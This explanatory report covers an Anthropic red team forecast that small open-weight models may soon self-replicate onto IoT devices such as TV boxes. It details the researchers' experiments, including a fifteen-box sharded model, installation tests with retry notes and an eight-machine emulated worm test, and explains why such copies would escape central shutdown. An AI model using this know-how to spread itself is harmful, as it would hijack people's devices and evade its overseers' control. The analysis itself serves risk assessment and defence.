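# Anthropic's October 2026 forecast that small AI models could self-replicate by the end of 2026

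## What did Anthropic predict in October 2026?

On 12 October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, forecast on its website that small AI models might soon be able to copy themselves from one cheap household device to the next without help. The researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, work on the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities and security problems in AI models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that small models "may be months away from being capable enough to self-replicate" on everyday internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

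Anthropic predicted that if small models keep improving at their current pace, one of them will match the test result of GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the end of 2026. In that test, GLM-5.2 spread a working model across a small network of simulated devices. Anthropic said working replicators built on small models might follow soon after that. News organisations covered the post within a day, and several reported a much stronger claim.

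### The vocabulary

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size, so a "9B" model has nine billion of them. The file's size also depends on how precisely it records each number. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Adrian Saxton (2026), who writes about AI security, describes putting a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that runs his house lights. He used a version cut down to four bits per number, which took up 768 MB. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters needs at least 15 gigabytes. Zhou and Freeman use 30 billion parameters as their cutoff, and "small model" here means a model of that size or below. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are much larger, and some may have more than 5 trillion parameters,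 according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, a report for Fortune.

A computer needs more than a model's file to use the model. It must also load the weights into memory and run the software that turns an input into output, one piece of text at a time. This process is called inference, and it is the hard part on cheap hardware. Anyone can download and run the file of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 or one of Google's Gemma models. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself, and customers send their requests to machines that the company controls or rents.

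Self-replication means that a model gets a working copy of itself running on another machine without human help. The model has to find a suitable machine, gain access, transfer its weights and start inference there, and the new copy has to be able to repeat the process. End-to-end replication means completing the whole cycle in one run. Discussions of AI risk often mention self-replication together with self-improvement, but they are different, because a self-replicating model produces a copy that is no more capable than the original.

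Zhou and Freeman start from a larger worry called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which a model deploys and spreads itself outside human control and adapts to new conditions. A model that copies itself without help has self-replicated even if a researcher told it to do so, but it has not escaped anyone's control and may have no tendency to try.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human involvement, and a botnet is a network of hijacked devices under common control. The standard example of both is Mirai, which in 2016 took over large numbers of poorly secured cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Everyday objects with an internet connection, such as these, are called the "internet of things", or IoT. The comparison with Mirai appears in an Ars Technica report that Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models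 Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes at length.

A weight-based replicator would carry the model's own weights, or download them again from a public site, and run them on each machine it reached. Zhou and Freeman write that the weights would "become part of the malware payload", which is whatever hostile software delivers to its target. Such a program would appeal to an attacker because it could work out what to do on a device nobody had prepared it for, while an ordinary worm follows fixed instructions and works on the devices its author planned for. In the researchers' tests, a 9B model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The drawback is that a payload containing a language model takes up gigabytes.

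### One date among four statements

Zhou and Freeman's summary contains one statement about the present and three about the future, some firmer than others. Shortening the forecast to "AI will self-replicate by the end of the year" leaves out these differences.

| What the authors state | When | Hedge or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small models complete many of the individual steps of replication, but make mistakes when they string them together | October 2026 | None |
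| Small models are capable enough to self-replicate on commercial IoT devices | "months away" | "may be" |
| Small models match GLM-5.2's level in simplified tests | End of 2026 | If they improve at their historical rate |
| Small weight-based replicators are possible | "soon after" | "may be" |

Only the third row has a date, which was less than twelve weeks away when the post was published. "If small models improve at their historical rate", Anthropic writes, then "they'll match this capability level by the end of this year". The surrounding sentences use "may", but this one uses "will", so its only caution is in the if-clause. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), published by The Dispute Index, a site that records public disagreements and the sources on each side, reports that Anthropic calls the timing a rough estimate elsewhere in the post. The word "rough"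 does not appear in the first two paragraphs, and many readers probably read no further.

"This capability level" refers to a test result in which GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The devices were emulated and asked for no login, and Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. A small model could therefore match that result on schedule and still fail to get into a real TV box that requires a password. The statement about "commercial" devices in the second row is a much more ambitious claim because it concerns real products. Zhou and Freeman use "may" when they extend the test result to those products, and their critics mostly dispute how far the result supports that step.

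The last statement has no date. "Soon after" refers to the time following a conditional event, and Anthropic does not say how many months would have to pass before a reader could fairly call the prediction wrong.

The post's title, "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", is less precise than its text. It is in the present tense and doesn't mention that the forecast concerns small models and is some months away. It also combines results from different experiments. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that went through the full copying cycle, is large, while the model that the researchers ran on a stack of TV boxes was small and did not replicate. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and heads the software company CIQ, objected on X that the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline". He has a point about the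 headline, though his objections go further.

### How the press reported it

Most outlets kept the word "may" but tended to leave out the milestone, which obscured the difference between passing a simplified test and spreading across real devices.

Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) opened with an accurate version of the "months away" sentence. It later reported that small models would be able to "autonomously replicate" by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past pace. This kept the forecast's condition but replaced its milestone, a score equal to GLM-5.2's, with the ability itself. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran the story without its opening sentence, so only the headline's "may soon" softened the stronger claim for its readers. Reuters also made two smaller errors in the same direction. Zhou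 and Freeman credit small models with "many of the individual steps" of replication, which Reuters changed to "the many steps needed", as if the models could do every step separately. Reuters also described replicators as "targeting data center processors". Zhou and Freeman do call those processors an obvious target, but they argue that a replicator could manage without them.

The next report, ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), quoted the "months away" sentence in full, then said that small models "might be able to autonomously replicate by the end of this year". The wording is close to Reuters' but omits the if-clause. "Might" is accurate, but ABC doesn't tell readers that the date depends on a trend continuing, so they can't tell what would make the forecast fail.

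Nolan's article for Fortune states the forecast twice, first loosely and then accurately. Near the top, she writes that small models cannot yet complete the whole process and that Anthropic expects the gap to close by the end of the year. Several paragraphs later, she explains that the researchers tracked how fast small open models had improved and estimated that one "could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026".

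Euronews' headline, *Anthropic warns AI will soon self-replicate and spread beyond data centres* (2026), had the boldest wording. It replaced "may be capable" with "will", although Euronews' summary of the article said "may be mere months away". The summary also described models as hard to stop "should they decide to carry out cyberattacks", which adds a motive that the forecast does not need. CBS News and Ars Technica were more restrained. The CBS News headline, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026), described only an ability. Ars Technica, in the passage that Slashdot reproduces, gave the date as "by next year" and left out the condition, but its reporter added that the experiment had revealed significant difficulties and that the finding was "necessarily tempered".

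None of these outlets wrote flatly that AI will self-replicate by the end of 2026. But Reuters and ABC applied the year-end date to what the test is a proxy for, rather than to the test itself, which changes what a reader would expect to see in January. Only the Dispute Index includes all three of the condition, the comparison with GLM-5.2 and the original phrase "rough estimate". Its editors set out to cover the argument as well as the post, and were still updating the page on 19 October.

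### What the authors did not claim

Zhou and Freeman do not claim that a self-spreading AI exists. They write, in a line that Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their evidence comes from their own isolated experiments, and they report no case of a model copying itself across other people's devices.

The forecast centres on small open-weight models from other developers and is not about Claude. The benchmark those models have to reach also comes from another company's model. Some of the alarm in October seems to have come from the belief that Anthropic was admitting to something its own products were doing, which nothing in the post supports.

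The forecast also covers what models can do, but not whether they would do it unprompted. In the network test, the researchers planted the worm on one machine and instructed it to spread. A small self-replicating model in the real world could start the same way, with instructions from someone who wants a botnet. The danger would then be that criminals had a new tool, even if the model had no tendency to escape on its own.

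Anthropic expected this kind of replicator to spread slowly, not in a sudden outbreak, with the number of infected devices taking days to double. It was concerned that the replicator would be hard to stop, because there would be no central point to shut off.

### Self-replication as a danger sign

AI companies can retrain, restrict or turn off a misbehaving model because they know where it runs. Safety researchers argue, according to Nolan, that once copies are running in places their creators don't know about, nobody can easily track them down. Self-replication therefore undermines the way companies fix most other failures, and it has been on lists of AI "red lines" for years. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which thousands of researchers and public figures endorsed, singled it out.

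Earlier guidelines from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ranked self-replication without human intervention among the gravest risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards its models need as they gain dangerous abilities. In February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy, the company dropped self-replication from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2026, its red team said publicly that small models were approaching the ability to self-replicate.

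This is awkward, but it matters less for the forecast than it may seem, because the policy binds Anthropic only in how it handles its own models. No version of it would cover a small open-weight model that someone else has released and that anyone can run on their own hardware. Zhou and Freeman's advice is therefore about defence. ABC News quotes them as urging people to harden their systems against such replicators and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

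## Why did the forecast concern small models and not frontier models?

Zhou and Freeman wrote about models that a hobbyist can run at home, partly because bigger models had already reached the level in question. In the simplified tests, they write, "GLM-5.2 and stronger models are capable of end to end replication". A forecast that a frontier model would reach that level by December would already have been out of date when it was published, but the timing for small models was still an open question. Fears about AI escaping human control usually concern the biggest models, and Nolan names OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos as examples of the systems behind most of the recent worry.

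A weight-based replicator needs a model that can manage the copying and is small enough to fit on the devices it copies itself to. GLM-5.2, the open model that managed the copying, was too big for the emulated devices, so the researchers ran it on a separate server, as The Dispute Index reports, and it directed the copying from there. It installed a different model, Meta's Llama3.1-8B, on each device, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a cybersecurity firm's summary of the research. In October 2026, the models that came closer to fitting on the devices could not manage the copying.

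### Who can switch it off

Nolan writes that models with trillions of parameters have to run in data centres, where a developer can more easily monitor them and turn them off. If copies appeared where they shouldn't, the developer could check its records and cut off the machines running them. A copy that escaped the data centre would still need suitable hardware, most of which belongs to firms that charge a lot for it and have good reason to notice unpaid use.

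Nobody could centrally shut off a replicator built on a small open-weight model. If Google withdrew its Gemma models, for example, every copy that people have already downloaded would keep working.

Large models can also be open, however. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and people outside the company can run it on their own hardware. Downing (2026), in *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build*, describes a hobbyist who ran it on a single home server at 3.11 tokens per second. The server had two gaming graphics cards and a large bank of Optane, a type of memory that Intel no longer makes. Moving nearly half the model into ordinary memory had raised the speed by 41%.

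So very large models do not always need a data centre. But this machine was custom-built, with memory modules that needed their own fans, and a worm would find very few like it. A developer loses control of a model when its weights are public, but the model has millions of possible hosts only if it is also small.

A worm could get around the size problem by running only a light program on the hijacked device, which would send questions over the internet to a frontier model and act on the answers. But the company behind that model could then shut the worm down by closing the account. The researchers tested a milder version of this, in which a 9B model had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser while it set up new hardware. Red Code reports no measurable improvement. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, explains that the small model did not know what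 to ask when it got stuck.

A replicator that downloaded its weights again on each new device would also rely to some extent on a central point, the public site hosting them, which could take the file down or block suspicious downloads. Copies of a popular model exist in many other places, so this would probably slow a replicator more than stop it. A replicator that carried its own weights wouldn't depend on any site, but it would have to move gigabytes from one device to the next, which is easier to notice.

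The forecast concerned small models partly because attackers have already broken into millions of smart devices, and frontier models are far too big to run on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that makers of IoT devices have often shipped them with weak security. She gives two examples of attacks on such devices. A network linked to the Chinese state took control of 1,500 routers and other devices earlier in 2026, and a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. 量子位 adds that the makers of such boxes rarely send out security updates, so weaknesses that attackers find tend to stay open.

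### How much memory a model takes

To find the memory that a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits used for each, then divide by 8, because a byte is 8 bits:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models at 16 bits per parameter. People who run them on modest hardware usually compress them to 8 or 4 bits and accept some loss of quality. Gemma4-26B-A4B, the Google model in the TV-box experiment, has about 26 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 13 GB (26 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte), which is too much for a TV box with 4 GB of memory. Splitting them equally across fifteen boxes puts about 0.9 GB on each.

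The table applies the same calculation to other models. Its last column gives the number of boxes each model would need if every box took 0.9 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | TV boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 5 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 13 GB | 15 |
| A model at the forecast's cutoff | 30 billion | 15 GB | 17 |
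| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | about 1,600 |
| A frontier model of the largest rumoured size | 5 trillion | 2.5 TB | about 2,800 |

These are minimums, since a running model also needs working memory, and longer texts need more of it. oMLX's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it-oQ4*, a page of measurements from a high-end Mac, lists peak memory use for a 4-bit version of the TV-box model as 14.4 GB with a short text and 18.7 GB with a text of 64,000 tokens. Spread evenly over fifteen boxes, that would be between 1.0 and 1.2 GB each, so the simple sum is a little low but close enough.

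The formula is less reliable when a model has to fit in the limited memory of a single device. Saxton had prepared a 4B version of Gemma 3 for the small computer that runs his lights. The formula puts its weights at 2 GB at 4 bits. His script estimated that the model would need about 3.6 GB in practice, and the computer had only 3 GB free, so the script did not load it.

The researchers almost certainly used a compressed version of the model. At 16 bits, it would take 52 GB, or about 3.5 GB per box, which would leave almost nothing for Android and the inference software. At 8 bits, it would take 1.7 GB per box.

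For very large models, even the table's last column understates the difficulty. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and the easy way to divide a model is to give each machine some whole layers. If a 5-trillion-parameter model had a hundred layers, each would take 25 GB at 4 bits, about six times the memory of a TV box. The model would need more than 600 layers for even one layer to fit on a box. Running such a model on TV boxes would therefore require splitting individual layers across boxes, which would then have to exchange data many times for every layer. This would be far too slow over ordinary home connections.

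### The fifteen TV boxes

The hardware for the experiment cost about $825. The researchers bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory, for roughly $55 apiece and connected them to the same local network. 量子位 reports that they gave each box two of the model's layers, thirty in all.

Each box only has to hold its own small part of the model. To produce a token, the first box runs its two layers and passes the result to the second box, which runs the next two, and so on until the fifteenth box has finished and the model can choose its next token. That token goes back to the first box, and the process repeats.

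The chain produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 English words) takes 43 minutes. The same model produces 25.7 tokens per second on the Jetson AGX Orin, a compact Nvidia computer with 64 GB of memory, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 26B-A4B*. The Mac in oMLX's measurements reached 102 tokens per second.

Adding boxes to a chain like this adds memory but no speed, because the boxes work in turn. During a single answer, fourteen of the fifteen are always idle. A group of cheap boxes therefore has a fair amount of memory but very little processing power, so it suits a model that needs memory more than processing power.

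Gemma4-26B-A4B is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. Jetson AI Lab, citing Google's documentation, says it has 25.2 billion parameters, of which only 3.8 billion are active at a time (the "A4B" in the name). All 25.2 billion have to stay in memory, because the next token may use different experts. But the hardware only does calculations with the active ones, so the model runs at closer to the speed of a 4B model.

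At 4 bits, the active parameters come to 1.9 GB per token, compared with 12.6 GB for the full set. A "dense" model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need between six and seven times as much work. If its speed fell in proportion, the 1,000-token answer would take nearly five hours, though the real figure would be somewhat lower because the time data spends travelling between boxes wouldn't grow in the same way. Using only some of the parameters for each token reduces quality only slightly, since Google's own benchmarks put the model close to a dense one with 31 billion parameters on many reasoning and coding tasks.

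According to 量子位, the researchers divided Gemma and installed the pieces by hand, so the model did not find the boxes or spread itself across them. The experiment tested whether a model of useful size can run at all on devices this cheap. A replicator would also have to recruit fifteen suitable devices, divide itself among them and repair the chain when one dropped out. This is much harder than the separate setup test, in which a 9B model installed an 8B model on most types of hardware.

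### What two million boxes would add up to

The researchers then asked how much computing power a replicator would have if it took over a botnet as large as Kimwolf at its peak. A botnet of that size, with two million devices, could be divided into about 133,000 groups of fifteen, each able to run one copy of the model. According to 量子位, the groups would together produce 80,000 tokens per second, as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard processor for AI data centres. Stanciuc also gives the figure of 40 chips.

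The total of 80,000 tokens per second doesn't quite match the other figures. At 0.39 tokens per second each, 133,000 groups would produce about 52,000. To reach 80,000, each group would have to produce 0.6 tokens per second, about 50% more than the real boxes did. Groups of ten boxes running at the measured speed would also produce close to 80,000, but there would then be 200,000 copies. 量子位 does not give the assumption behind the higher total. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison with data-centre hardware. At the same rate per chip, 52,000 tokens per second is the output of 26 H100s, and with either total, two million hijacked devices are equivalent to a few racks of equipment in a data centre.

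Even the lower total assumes good conditions. The fifteen boxes in the experiment shared a local network, while Kimwolf's were scattered across homes, few of which have fifteen boxes. Most groups would therefore have to pass their results over the internet. If this added 50 milliseconds to each step, a round of fifteen steps would take about three-quarters of a second longer, and the speed would drop from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens per second, which is tolerable.

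Unreliable devices would be a bigger problem. People unplug TV boxes, and a chain stops if any box in it goes offline. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would be online at once only 46% of the time. A working replicator would need spare boxes holding the same layers, so the same two million devices could run fewer copies. Unplugging one box would make no difference to the network as a whole, as 量子位 writes, but the copy using that box would stop until it found a replacement.

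### Too slow, too weak or not worth the trouble

A very slow model could still be dangerous on a TV box that its owner never checks, because nobody is waiting for its answers. At 0.39 tokens per second, a model needs 43 minutes to write a page of text, which would make it useless to a person waiting for a reply. Red Code gives Anthropic's estimates of the time it would take to prepare a new device: 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B, and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B. At that speed, a model could produce between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens in the time estimated for Gemma4-26B-A4B. The main disadvantage of being slow is that defenders get several days to notice something.

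The speed could also improve. Saxton's board, which also had 4 GB of memory, ran its 768 MB model at about 13 tokens per second, reading roughly 10 GB of weights every second. At that rate, Gemma4-26B-A4B, which uses 1.9 GB for each token, would produce about five tokens per second, more than ten times what the boxes achieved. The comparison is rough because the devices differ and a chain of machines always loses some time passing data along. But it suggests that better software or slightly better boxes would beat 0.39 tokens per second. 量子位 points out that manufacturers are also putting stronger chips into robot vacuums, smart speakers and cooker hoods so that these devices can run their own AI features.

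Weakness is a more serious objection than slowness. Saxton gave his 1B model a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It handled the kitchen light correctly, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. He thought that the 4B version would probably have avoided the mistake, but that was the one that did not fit. He concludes that "the compute is no longer the hard part", which seems too generous given his own results. On a single 4 GB device computing power was still part of the difficulty, because the model that fitted was not good enough and the better one needed more memory than he could spare. (An attacker would care less than he did about leaving room for the device's normal job.)

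The TV-box experiment showed that a group of boxes can hold a much better model than one box can, but a replicator that runs this way depends on many devices at once. It would need fewer boxes if smaller models became more capable. A 9B model needs about five, and if a model of that size could direct the whole copying process, running it on cheap hardware would be much more plausible. The forecast doesn't require a model that small. It would come true with a model of 30 billion parameters, and a dense model of that size would run far more slowly on the boxes than Gemma did.

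A small, slow model running on stolen TV boxes would usually be unable to compete with far better models on proper hardware at writing software for money or carrying out elaborate fraud, and it would fall further behind each year as the best models improved. But it might remain good enough to break into neglected devices, whose owners have never changed the password, long after it had stopped being competitive at anything else.

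Taking over TV boxes would still be a poor way to collect computing power. If two million devices match 40 H100s, as estimated, it takes 50,000 boxes to match one chip. A standard H100 server has eight chips, so an attacker who got into one server would gain as much computing power as from 400,000 boxes. Zhou and Freeman accept that data-centre processors are a valuable target, and they cite earlier work in which AI agents copied model weights across a cluster of them. But a server has an operator who can turn it off, so the boxes are useful mainly to someone who cares more about staying online than about computing power.

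A small replicator could run on many machines between a TV box and a data centre. A model that needs about 15 GB of memory fits on one good gaming graphics card with 24 GB, like either of the two in the server that Downing describes, so it would not need a chain of fifteen devices. Home computers with such cards are much rarer than cheap TV boxes and usually better protected. But a single one could run the model at dozens of tokens per second, and its owner might well assume that the fan noise came from running a game.

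## Which steps of copying themselves can small models already do?

A model that fits on cheap hardware still has to copy itself there, which 量子位 divides into four steps: the model finds another machine, gains the ability to run programs on it, gets inference working there, and then continues from the new copy. Zhou and Freeman say models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do "many" of these steps. Their best evidence is for getting inference to work, which a 9B model did on most of the hardware they tried. There is much less evidence that small models can break into devices, and the small models in the researchers' network test never produced a copy to continue from.

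### Finding a machine and getting in

Worms have found new machines without any AI for decades. Mirai tried one internet address after another until a device answered. A small model could write a program that does the same or use an existing one, so finding new machines is unlikely to hold a replicator back.

Gaining the ability to run programs on a machine is harder to generalise about, because some devices are much better protected than others. For small models, 量子位 goes too far in writing that security benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitBench have repeatedly shown that AI can find targets and break into them. In CyberGym, an AI agent receives a description of a flaw that somebody else has found in open-source software, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw does not by itself give the agent control of a device. The highest scores on tests of this kind come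 from frontier models, so they are weak evidence about a model with nine billion parameters.

Breaking into an off-brand TV box may not take much skill, though. *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, an article by 林 (2026) for the Taiwanese outlet 媒角抵加, cites an analysis of the Kimwolf botnet by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that some boxes left the factory with a maintenance interface switched on, and that attackers used it to install their software without logging in. This took only ordinary code, which a replicator could reuse on such devices, leaving the model only the other steps of copying itself.

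The network test doesn't fill this gap in the evidence, because its emulated devices required no login and, as 林 points out, the models did not have to exploit a complicated flaw.

### Getting inference to work

量子位 considers this the step where automated programs fail. The machine needs a driver for its processor, inference software built for that processor, compatible versions of the supporting libraries, and a version of the model compressed enough to fit in its memory. A mistake in any of these choices usually produces an error message, which often points to the wrong cause.

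A weight-based replicator has to set up inference only because it carries a language model. An ordinary worm's payload is a small program, and its developers can prepare versions in advance for the common types of processor, as Mirai's developers did. In that sense, the ability to "figure out unfamiliar devices", which Zhou and Freeman present as an advantage over other malware, partly compensates for a problem that other malware doesn't have.

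An ordinary worm could also carry an installation script written for one design of TV box, which would work on every identical box but stop at the first error its programmer had not foreseen. 新智元's *Anthropic惊人预警* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, contrasts this kind of fixed code with a model that can analyze an unfamiliar device's logs and write a new script for it. The model can guess what went wrong, try a fix and read the next error.

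In a test, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, install Llama3.1-8B on nine kinds of hardware, including a Jetson Nano (a small Nvidia computer), a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card. According to 量子位, Qwen used the error logs, wrote its own scripts to install missing software, and got Llama running on eight of the nine.

This result is impressive for such a small model, but it measures how many kinds of hardware Qwen could handle, not how reliably. In a related test on unfamiliar IoT hardware, Qwen succeeded on its first attempt only 45% of the time. At that rate, a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so it could get inference running on nearly every kind of hardware while failing more than half the time.

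The task was also somewhat easier than it would have been for a model to copy itself. Inference software has long supported Llama3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, but a newer model such as Qwen3.5-9B may need newer software that is harder to install on an old device. The two models are nearly the same size, so they need similar amounts of memory. Many people also already run language models on Macs, Jetson boards and gaming PCs, so a model has probably seen far more instructions for those devices in training than for an off-brand TV box.

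新智元 reports that more capable models, such as GLM-5.2, completed the set-up faster and more reliably. A new copy can't start looking for its own targets until inference is running, so a more capable model would spread faster even if it was no better at breaking in.

### Notes from earlier attempts

The 45% figure is Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in the first of six generations of the set-up task, which the researchers ran using a framework called Memento. When an attempt failed or got stuck, Memento started a fresh instance of the model and gave it the error logs, debugging notes and strategies from earlier attempts. Later generations succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time, with no change to the model's weights.

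Both Chinese articles call this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The comparison makes the result sound stranger than it is, because each generation was the same model with notes from earlier generations to read before it started. 新智元 also says the notes were written after a failed "infection", but the test covered only installing a model, so 84% is not the rate at which a worm would take over devices.

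Whether the notes helped more than simply trying again depends on what the percentages count. If each one is the success rate of that generation's own attempts, retries without notes would have stayed at about 45%, so the notes did help. The improvement would be even more impressive if the framework passed on only the failed cases, because later generations would have faced the harder ones.

The first interpretation is probably right. Nolan writes that success rose to "as high as 84%" in later generations, which sounds more like a rate that went up and down than a running total of cases solved, which can't fall. If the percentages were running totals, the notes would look useless. Plain retries with a 45% success rate would solve 70% of cases by the second generation, 83% by the third and 97% by the sixth, if each attempt was independent. A peak of 84% would be worse than that.

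Some of the rise could still be luck. If every generation had the same number of trials, the smallest number that would produce all three percentages is 31, with 14, 19 and 26 successes. With 31 trials each, the rise from 14 to 19 could easily be chance, but a rise from 14 to 26 would be unlikely to happen by chance. So the notes probably helped, though the size of their effect is less certain than the highest percentage suggests.

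How much the notes help also depends on what they contain. A warning that a library crashes on a certain board is very useful on an identical board but almost useless on a different one. This might not matter much for a replicator, since a botnet like Kimwolf consists mostly of similar devices, and one good set of notes could work on a great many of them. The notes are only text, so they would add almost nothing to a payload of several gigabytes.

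The notes helped but advice from Claude Opus 4.8 did not, probably because Qwen often didn't know what to ask. The framework gave each new instance the notes automatically, but to get help from the adviser, Qwen had to ask a useful question, which for a broken installation requires some idea of what is wrong. This evidence suggests that a small model can't make up for its weaknesses just by having access to a stronger one, although an adviser that read the error logs itself might have done better.

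### From single steps to a full run

The small models did much worse when they had to complete the whole cycle. 林 reports that in the network test, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B failed to get inference working on any machine that counted. GLM-5.2 completed the test. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, also scored zero, even though its 80 billion parameters put it well above the forecast's cutoff.

Qwen3.5-9B's result of zero is lower than its other results would suggest. If it had five trials, as GLM-5.2 did, and a 45% chance of setting up its first target in each, it would fail to set up any targets in all five only about 5% of the time. Either the emulated Android devices were harder to set up than the hardware in the other tests, or the model failed at another step in the cycle.

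When researchers test a step separately, they can give the model the right files in the right place and one clear goal. In a full run, each step starts with whatever the previous one left behind. A model may install the inference software correctly but in the wrong place for the next step, or decide that a transfer has finished when half the file is missing. It also has to keep track of a much longer task. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built RepliBench, a collection of separate replication tasks, but does not claim that success on all of them "guarantees end-to-end replication capability".

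Saxton's experiment with his house lights included an example of this kind of failure. He told the 1B model to reply with a command in a fixed format and nothing else, then asked it to dim the hall light to about a third. It chose the right light and a brightness of 33, but wrapped the command in formatting marks he had told it to leave out. A program expecting the exact format might reject the whole command. His remedy was ordinary software outside the model that removes the marks and checks each command before acting on it. A replicator's author could catch some mistakes in the same way, so the whole system could make fewer errors than the small model does on its own.

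A worm that starts on one machine in a network of eight has seven left to reach. If it gets one attempt at each, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, its chance of reaching all seven is *p*⁷. At 45%, the rate for Qwen's first generation, that is about 0.4%. At 84%, it is about 30%. GLM-5.2 reached all seven machines four times out of five. A model with only one attempt at each would need a success rate of about 97% to match that.

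These figures apply the success rate for set-up to the whole cycle, which overstates the small model's chances because it could also fail while getting in or transferring files. But they also allow no second attempts, which greatly understates its chances. If the model can try each machine up to *k* times, its chance of succeeding on one machine is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and its chance of reaching all seven is that chance raised to the seventh power.

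| Success rate per attempt | One attempt per machine | Up to two | Up to three | Up to five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.4% | 8% | 28% | 70% |
| 61% | 3% | 32% | 65% | 94% |
| 84% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

With five attempts at each machine, even the model with a 45% success rate would usually reach all seven. But if Anthropic's estimate of 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B to prepare a new device covers a single attempt, preparing each device at that success rate would take two and a half to five days on average. The model would also have to notice when an attempt had failed, which small models are not always good at.

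The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. If a TV box lacks a driver that the model needs, a fifth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. At the extreme, a 45% success rate could mean that the model always succeeds on 45% of device types and never on the others, so retrying would not help. But on a network of seven identical devices, the model would then have a 45% chance of reaching all seven, because a method that worked on one would work on the rest. That is over a hundred times the chance it would have if attempts were independent. The emulated devices in the network test all ran the same system, so a single obstacle may explain the small models' scores of zero.

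A worm that fails on one device can try another, and it will keep spreading as long as each copy produces more than one new copy on average.

Errors also build up within each step, since a step like setting up inference can take dozens of actions. Suppose a full cycle takes 200 actions and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each action right 99% of the time would finish about 13% of runs, while one that gets 99.9% right would finish about 82%. An improvement that barely shows in a test of any single action could therefore take a small model from rarely completing the cycle to usually completing it.

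## What did the eight-machine test show?

In the eight-machine test, a model had to complete the whole copying cycle by itself. GLM-5.2 achieved a near-perfect result, and the forecast expects small models to reach that level. But GLM-5.2 installed Llama3.1-8B rather than a copy of itself, and none of the machines required a login. The test showed that a model anyone can download could manage a long replication task that the other open models failed, but it did not show that a model can copy itself.

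### How the test worked

Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall so that nothing could spread beyond them. Each machine ran an emulator, software that makes one kind of computer behave like another, so it looked like an Android device from the outside. The researchers planted a worm on one machine. Nolan describes its task as finding the other machines, copying itself to them and setting up a working AI model on each.

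The test used two language models. GLM-5.2 made the decisions from its separate server. The worm carried the weights of the other model, Llama3.1-8B, along with a framework, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and sends back the results.

GLM-5.2 had to find each new machine on the network, connect to it, transfer the files and get Llama running. 量子位 reports that a new generation of the worm started only after the installation had passed a check. This made the results more trustworthy, since models sometimes mark unfinished jobs as complete. The new worm then looked for more machines, still under GLM-5.2's direction, and no human helped during the run.

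### What each model achieved

Press accounts name four open-weight models that took the test. The three scores of zero come from the Taiwanese outlet 媒角抵加.

| Model | Parameters | Machines with a working copy of Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Well above 30 billion | All eight in four trials, seven in the fifth |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | None |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | None |
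| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | None |

The scores are all either near-perfect or zero, and a model that fails at the first step gets the same score as one that connects, transfers every file and then can't start Llama. The 80-billion-parameter model may have come much closer to succeeding than the 9-billion-parameter one, but their scores wouldn't show it.

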